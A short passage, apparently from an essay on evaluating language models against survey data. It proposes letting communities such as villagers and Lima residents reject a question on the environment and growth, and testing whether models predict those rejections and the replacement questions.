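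No experiment with language models seems to have let a community reject a question and then tested a model against the replacement. In a small trial, researchers could show villagers and city residents the item on the environment and growth, ask each group whether the question makes sense to them and what they would ask instead, and record any rejection as a result. A model would then have to predict which questions a group would reject as well as how the group would answer the others. Researchers would lose some comparisons. For example, if the villagers preferred to ask whether the mountain had agreed to the mine, there would be no percentage from Lima to compare with theirs.
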